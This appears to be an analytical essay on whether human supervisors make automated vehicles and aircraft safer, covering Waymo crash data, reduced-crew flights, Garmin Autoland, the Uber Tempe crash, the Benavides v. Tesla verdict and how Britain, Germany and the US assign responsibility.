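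Jang also found a problem with relying on descriptions written by the companies. Separate data on where the vehicles made contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes. When Jang used a language model to extract the same detail from the companies' descriptions, it identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only seven of those crashes. He attributes the difference to how the companies framed events. The IIHS researchers read the same kind of descriptions. People may be less easily misled by the framing than a model, but the researchers had no independent account of most crashes.

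Other critics want better data before they draw conclusions. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was sceptical because data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. According to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, the US insurers' association NAMIC wants credible claims data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members price automated miles differently. IIHS's president partly agreed, calling the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but saying that the reporting system could not keep track of a large expansion (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

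Crash rates also leave out other kinds of harm. If a car blocks an ambulance, for example, a patient could die without the death appearing in any crash comparison. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found hundreds of reported incidents, including cars that obstructed emergency crews and stalled cars that police had to deal with. Waymo said these incidents were a tiny fraction of its rides.

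The comparison also omits freeways. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo has cited its 82 and 95 per cent reductions in earlier disputes, but these have no bearing on the closed lanes that led California to restrict its freeway driving.

### Whether a driver on board would help

The record compares Waymo's cars with ordinary drivers, many of whom are tired, drunk or looking at a phone. Testing the fourth premise requires comparing the same car with and without a supervisor. The IIHS study could not do this because Waymo's published mileage covers only cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

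The break-even condition allows a rough estimate of how much a supervisor could help. In 10 of the 64 crashes, Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor. If the same share applied to injury crashes in Waymo's larger record, its cars would be mainly responsible for about 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. A supervisor who caught half of those would prevent 0.05 per million miles. Adding 0.05 would cancel out that benefit, and this is only about one seventieth of the 3.77 injury crashes per million miles that ordinary drivers are involved in.

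A good supervisor might manage that, since they would rarely touch the controls and might also avoid some crashes that other drivers cause. Ten crashes is also a small sample. But the calculation shows that a supervisor has little room to improve safety, and that a few mistakes would cancel the gain.

The cars achieved their record with help from remote staff, which Waymo describes as part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. The record therefore doesn't show how the cars would do without that help. It supports moving supervisors out of the vehicle, but not doing without them altogether.

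### How many miles it takes to show that fewer people die

Fatal crashes are too rare for the IIHS study to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. The cars had none in 50 million miles, but at the human rate in the same areas they would have had only about one. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a clean record would have to extend. If a fleet has r deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is:

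(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−r × n)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet is no worse, it has to drive so far that a fleet with exactly the human rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

n = ln(20) ÷ r = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

When the report came out, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock estimated that a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million. Waymo has since driven that far. It said in an earlier update that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million miles in early July 2026 and reached about 360 million by the start of December.

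However, the rule applies only to a record without deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different vehicle then struck and killed him. Neither crash seems to have been the Waymo's fault, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which one driver was blameless, so leaving these out would be unfair. With one death the fleet needs about 435 million miles, and with two about 578 million.

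The result depends as much on the benchmark as on the mileage. The national rate includes freeways, which are safer per mile than city streets. The rate for human drivers in the IIHS data is higher, at about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, partly because those data count every vehicle in a crash. Against that rate, a fleet with two fatal crashes would need only about 286 million miles to show that its own rate is lower. Waymo may have passed that point if it has had no other fatal crashes, but the company says it hasn't driven enough where it operates to reach a statistically significant result on deaths.

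Passing the test would show only that the cars are no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, before its rate could be estimated to within 20 per cent. At 4 million miles a week, that would take 42 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies based similar estimates on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Exact methods avoid that problem, but deaths would still be too rare to measure the rate quickly.

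Waymo's 271 million miles also combine many versions of its software, and an update could introduce a fault that none of the earlier versions had. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, suggests it is more realistic to ask how much the mileage adds to the confidence that engineers already had from their design and testing. Waymo has some evidence from testing. In simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo ran the simulations itself, and they can include only the kinds of crash that human drivers have.

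### Airliners with one pilot

The effect of an airliner's second pilot on safety is harder to judge than that of a driver in a robotaxi, because the second pilot supervises both the autopilot and the first pilot. Long flights carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns sleeping. Some manufacturers and airlines would like to use only two. Both would be in the cockpit for takeoff and landing, but during the cruise one would sleep while the other flew alone. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations. A more distant plan, single-pilot operation, would put only one pilot on the aircraft.

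Flying with fewer pilots would save airlines money and ease pilot shortages. Supporters add that the cruise is the least busy part of the flight, and that one pilot already flies alone then when the other goes to the toilet. European rules also let a pilot take a planned nap in the seat while a colleague flies.

On a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville in February 2024, the copilot lost consciousness while the captain was on a break outside the cockpit. The captain could not get back in at first, and for about ten minutes the Airbus A321 flew on autopilot with 205 people on board and no pilot able to control it. The copilot then recovered enough to open the door, and the captain diverted to Madrid. The autopilot had kept the aircraft safe, but the aircraft still needed a pilot to choose an airport and land.

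EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned a group led by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR to study both plans. In a report published in 2025, the group concluded that with present cockpits nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that a lone pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two. The group was concerned that a lone pilot might fall ill or asleep, would have nobody to check their actions, and would need to go to the toilet. A colleague woken in an emergency might also be groggy for some minutes. EASA decided to look first at how more advanced cockpits could make two-pilot flights safer.

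Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association and the American union ALPA, had long made similar objections. They argue that the second pilot catches everyday mistakes before they become emergencies, and that an emergency can give even two people more work than they can easily handle. The Air France 447 crash supports their argument for having an alert colleague in the cockpit, since the aircraft had already stalled when its captain returned from his break. But two pilots were at the controls throughout, so having a second pilot does not guarantee safety.

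The unions also warn about pilots who mean harm. In 2015 a Germanwings copilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. In the model, this counts as an accident that the supervisor caused, and a pilot who is routinely alone would have more opportunities to cause one.

The industry replies that these objections mostly concern today's aircraft. A new cockpit could check the pilot's condition, wake the other pilot early, and fly to an airport by itself if neither responded. In 2023 Airbus reported tests of an A350 that could choose a diversion airport and land there automatically. Manufacturers say they would reduce crews only if flights were at least as safe as they are now. But manufacturers stand to gain from smaller crews and the unions' members stand to lose jobs, so neither side's assurances are enough without evidence.

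That evidence will be hard to get. The airline association IATA counted seven fatal accidents in about 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. By the same rule that gives 275 million miles for cars, airlines would need more than 17 million flights with a smaller crew and no fatal accident to show that the smaller crew was no worse. Regulators could hardly allow a trial that large, so they would have to rely on simulators, analysis and records of smaller incidents. EASA's conclusion is therefore weaker than a finding that reduced crews are dangerous, but because flying is already so safe, it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a pilot.

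### Garmin's emergency landing system

Some small aircraft can land themselves if their only pilot collapses. The electronics company Garmin won US approval for its Autoland system in 2020, at first on a single-engine turboprop. A passenger can start the system by pressing a button, or it starts by itself if the pilot seems unable to fly. Autoland chooses a nearby runway based on length, weather and distance, avoids high ground, and broadcasts its planned landing by radio. After landing, it brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine.

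Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers had taken off from Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland started automatically, as designed, and told controllers that the pilot was incapacitated, but both pilots were conscious and could have switched it off. The operator said they chose to leave it on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

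Autoland is only a fallback for a human pilot, like the system that pulls fighter aircraft up before they hit the ground, so the break-even condition is much easier to meet. Controllers have occasionally talked a passenger through a landing, but most passengers left alone with an unconscious pilot would be unlikely to land safely. A system that landed successfully nine times out of ten would save most of them, as long as it rarely started by mistake and a healthy pilot could cancel it.

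Automation that worked nine times out of ten would be far too unreliable to replace an airliner's second pilot. Australian investigators found that a pilot became incapacitated on about one large airline flight in 34,000. At that rate, 40 million flights a year would produce nearly 1,200 cases, or roughly 600 if each aircraft carried one pilot instead of two. Many of these are stomach upsets, which may leave the pilot able to land. If one in ten of the 600 left nobody able to fly, there would be 60 emergencies a year. Automation that failed in a tenth of them would cause six accidents a year, almost doubling the 2024 total. To add no more than 1 per cent to that total, it could fail only about once in 860 emergencies.

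## Who is responsible when a supervised system fails

The four premises of the argument for human oversight all concern safety, but some people would keep a person in charge because they think somebody should answer for the harm when a machine injures or kills someone. On this view, a supervisor could be worth having even if they prevented no accidents.

The word "responsible" can mean that someone helped to cause an accident, that they could have prevented it, or that they are legally answerable for it. People are often responsible in one of these senses but not another. A driver whose brakes fail without warning may cause a crash they could not have prevented. A passenger who sees a cyclist and says nothing could have prevented a crash, but will rarely be legally answerable for it. An employer may have to pay for a crash that an employee caused, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

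In an automated car, the software may cause the crash, a supervisor may have had a chance to stop it, and a company decided how much the car would depend on that supervisor. In an ordinary car, the driver usually has all three roles.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

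One objection is that many jobs consist mainly of waiting for something rare. A lifeguard who reads a novel while a child drowns is still at fault, even though children seldom drown, because the lifeguard accepted the duty to watch and other people relied on it. A driver who switches on a level 2 system accepts a similar duty, and can watch the road without having any control over the software.

This reply is good when the supervisor didn't try, but much weaker when they did, because people in the vigilance experiments missed many signals while doing their best. Swimming pools rotate their lifeguards partly for this reason. An employer who assigns a monitoring task that hardly anyone could do deserves some of the blame when somebody fails at it.

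### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, was driving itself with Uber's software at about 44 mph (71 km/h). The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The NTSB's 2019 accident report reconstructed what the software did.

| Time before impact | What the software did |
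|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | Classified her as unknown and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Classified her as a bicycle again, predicted a collision and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

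The software detected Herzberg early but didn't correctly predict her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect her steady movement across the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent false braking. If hard braking could no longer avoid a collision after the delay, the software only slowed the car gently and alerted the driver. Uber also disabled Volvo's automatic braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter with that braking switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

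At 44 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 28 metres to stop, so Uber's car would have had to start braking 1.4 seconds before impact to avoid hitting Herzberg. Its sensors had detected her more than four seconds before that point. Even if the car had started braking that hard 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39.

Vasquez had looked down repeatedly during the trip, and her phone was streaming a television programme. She said she had only been listening to it. She looked up about a second before the crash and braked just after it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

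The NTSB also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its test drivers poorly and done too little about complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. The NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing as further factors.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

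The outcome fits Elish's description in that only the person in the driving seat was prosecuted. But Vasquez did not have "little control" in the ordinary sense, since the brake pedal worked and she probably would have had time to use it if she had been watching. The lifeguard objection therefore justifies blaming her, but not excusing Uber. Uber could have prevented the crash in several ways months earlier, without anyone having to react within seconds.

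### Benavides v. Tesla

A criminal court can convict a driver without deciding how much a company was also at fault, but a civil jury often has to set the company's share of the fault as a percentage. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami did this for a crash that had killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

On 25 April 2019, a couple were standing beside a parked SUV near a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was approaching in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control and raised the speed to 62 mph (100 km/h). He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit the SUV, which struck the couple.

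The pre-trial record contains strong evidence against both McGee and Tesla. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He knew he was responsible for reacting to stop signs, but he also believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the SUV but neither warned him nor braked.

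Tesla also had evidence that McGee was a poor supervisor. In three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often got it back by pulling over and shifting into Park, then into Drive. Tesla's system recorded this behaviour, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. After an earlier fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to suitable roads and monitor drivers better, but Tesla did not respond.

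The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because Autopilot worked on roads it wasn't designed for, checked the driver's attention only through the steering wheel, and would not brake for objects outside the lane. Tesla (2025) replied in its post-trial motion that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. It also said the plaintiffs' experts had never identified a 2019 car with all the features they wanted.

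The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so Tesla owed only its own share, plus punitive damages:

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) + $200 million ≈ $243 million

Punitive damages are meant to punish, so they can far exceed the defendant's share of the losses. Here they made up more than four fifths of the total. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

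It mattered a great deal that the victims were bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67 per cent responsible would collect nothing, however badly the carmaker behaved. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking.

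Tesla's best argument is that Autopilot didn't cause the crash. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and that limiting where Autopilot worked would not have stopped him from accelerating. But a driver who has to steer has a much stronger reason to look up, since a car at that speed can leave its lane within two seconds. The jury could reasonably conclude that automatic steering made it easier for McGee to search the floor for his phone.

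Tesla's claim about other cars in 2019 is weaker than it sounds, because General Motors had been selling Super Cruise, which had two of the three features, since 2017. A camera monitored the driver's face, and a map limited the system to certain motorways. Super Cruise did not brake for vehicles parked off the road, so it may not meet Tesla's demand for one car with all three features, but it does show that two of them were practical.

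In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. She said the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory ones. That cut would leave Tesla owing about $170 million.

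Much of the appeal is about what the verdict will encourage companies to do. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and other business groups argue that companies will drop safety features if they have to pay when reckless drivers misuse them. They add that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false activations. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products, as Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*.

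The Chamber's point about false activations is a good reason to be cautious about the braking theory. It has little bearing on the other two, because checking the driver's eyes, or preventing the system from switching on where the owner's manual says not to use it, would not make a car brake for no reason. Neither side has offered much evidence about how carmakers respond to verdicts like this one.

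Tesla asked the court again in November to vacate the verdict, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). The appeal was still undecided then.

### How Britain and Germany assign responsibility in advance

The Benavides verdict came more than four years after the family sued, and the parties still dispute who should be held responsible for the crash. Legislators can settle some questions of responsibility before a crash happens.

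Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat, whom it calls the user-in-charge. Once the government has authorized a car as self-driving, this person cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives while the system is on. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company responsible for the system or suspend the authorization. The user-in-charge still has to be fit to drive, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts.

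The protection ends if the car asks the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. This is a sensible limit, because the person is responsible for responding to a clear request, not for noticing a failure the car doesn't report. But someone who responds slowly could still be prosecuted, so the rule's fairness will depend on how much time cars give people to respond.

Victims don't have to wait for anyone to establish fault. Under a British law from 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays them and can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The 2024 Act became law in May of that year, but most of it needs detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. On that timetable, the protection for users-in-charge is not yet available. Level 2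 drivers will not get it even then, because their cars do not count as self-driving.

Germany's law on driverless vehicles, in force since July 2021, requires every such vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. Their duties begin mainly when the vehicle signals a problem, and it must send them the information they need to assess the problem.

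Approving a manoeuvre is remote assistance, in the terms used in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), because the vehicle still does the driving. Germany's separate rules for remote driving took effect in December 2025 for a five-year trial.

The technical supervisor is less likely than a test driver to become a moral crumple zone, because a trained person can do what the law requires. A supervisor could still make a mistake, as the remote agent in Austin did by wrongly telling a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. But the victim's compensation would not depend on blaming the supervisor. German law makes the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, liable for injuries even if the keeper was not careless, and the vehicle's insurance must also cover the supervisor.

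### Self-certification and the Cybercab

The United States has no comparable federal law on who is responsible for automated driving, so responsibility depends on state laws and on court rulings in individual cases. Federal rules mainly cover the vehicle itself, and carmakers certify their own compliance.

The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, has strained that system. The car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, although federal standards written for human drivers require them. Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets every applicable standard and began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says that the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards don't apply to the car.

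For example, one standard requires a foot control for the brakes, and the Cybercab has none. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. Among other things, the agency asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla answered by the extended deadline of 30 October, but in the public version of its reply it says only that the whole file is confidential.

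Tesla could have asked for an exemption, which lets a manufacturer deploy up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year. Amazon's Zoox received one in July 2026, according to Infobae's *Robotaxi de Tesla bajo la lupa* (2026). NHTSA proposed in June to drop the brake-pedal requirement for automated vehicles, but the existing standards apply until it finalizes the change. Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* (2026) notes that an audit is not an allegation of misconduct, and NHTSA had announced no finding by early November.

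The audit may show whether Tesla was entitled to sell the car without controls, but it will not settle who is responsible for a crash. A Cybercab passenger can hardly be blamed for failing to brake, so the company that built and runs the car is the natural defendant. Private ownership would complicate this, because an owner may be responsible for maintenance or for ignoring a recall. The Standard (2026) reports that Tesla hopes to deliver Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026.

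| Place | Who answers for the automated driving | What a person still has to do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The authorized company, with the insurer paying victims first | Stay fit to drive and respond to a request to take over | Law passed in 2024; full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Germany | The vehicle's keeper and its insurer, whoever was careless | Approve manoeuvres or switch the system off remotely | In force since 2021 |
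| United States | State laws and courts decide | Depends on the vehicle and the state | Cybercab audit open; changes to federal standards proposed |

### What drivers feel when automation fails silently

Under all three systems, level 2 drivers remain responsible for their cars. This seems fairer if they feel in control and know that they are responsible. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested how such feelings relate to what drivers do.

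In one study, 24 people drove a simulated car on a two-lane road. The car held 50 km/h by itself and helped to steer as it overtook slower traffic. Once in each automated drive, it headed for a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect them, and only the driver could prevent a collision. Each person did four drives with shared control, in which the driver and the automation both pushed on the steering wheel all the time, and four with traded control, in which the automation stopped steering whenever the driver steered firmly enough.

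Drivers reacted faster with shared control and stayed further from a collision. The researchers had expected 15 links between what drivers did and how they rated the drive, but found only one. Drivers felt less understood by the car when they had to fight its steering. Those who intervened more often did not report feeling more responsible.

Drivers who reacted later reported more control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. This may be chance, since 15 independent tests would have roughly a one in five chance of producing at least one result that strong even if no real links existed. If the effect is real, drivers could feel most in control when they have the least time left to react.

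In written answers, some participants said that having to supervise, or knowing they were legally accountable, made them feel responsible. One felt less responsible because the car could finish the manoeuvre without help, and another because their hands were off the wheel. One driver felt more responsible because they distrusted the automation, which suggests that drivers may feel less responsible as they come to trust a system.

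George and colleagues call the results preliminary. The participants were young people from one university who had been warned that the automation might cause collisions. They also experienced eight failures in about 15 minutes of driving, whereas a real driver may go years without one. The experiment still gives courts and carmakers a reason not to treat a driver's feeling of control as evidence that the driver was in control.

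### Whether accountability needs a human supervisor

The study by George and colleagues draws on a theory called meaningful human control, which requires that people can trace responsibility for what a machine does to at least one human. That human could be an engineer who approved the software or an executive who decided to deploy it, so the requirement can be met without a supervisor in the vehicle.

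Holding someone responsible is useful partly because it compensates the people harmed and gives somebody a reason to prevent the next accident. A company is usually better able than a driver to pay for the harm and prevent another accident. Few drivers could pay $129 million, and punishing Vasquez could not change how Uber's software classified a pedestrian. A company has the records of what went wrong and can repair every car it runs.

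The demand that someone be punished is harder to satisfy when a company is responsible, because a company can't go to prison and a fine may be just another expense. The whole Benavides judgment is about a quarter of 1 per cent of Tesla's revenue in 2024. The solution is to hold the people who run the company responsible for their own decisions. The British Act partly does this by allowing a nominated person at the company to be prosecuted if the company withholds safety information from regulators or gives them false safety information.

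Accountability is not a good reason, apart from safety, to keep a supervisor at the controls. If the supervisor can prevent accidents, safety already justifies the job, and it is fair to hold them responsible if they neglect it. If they can't, keeping them there gives the public someone to blame without making anyone safer, and may draw attention away from the people who could have fixed the problem.

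Holding the company responsible works only if it has the money or insurance to pay and if outsiders can find out what its vehicles did. The second condition is currently harder to meet, as Tesla's blank public file on the Cybercab shows. Regulators also need a penalty large enough to matter to a rich company. Suspending permission to operate, as California did with Waymo's freeway service, costs a company more each day until it fixes the problem.
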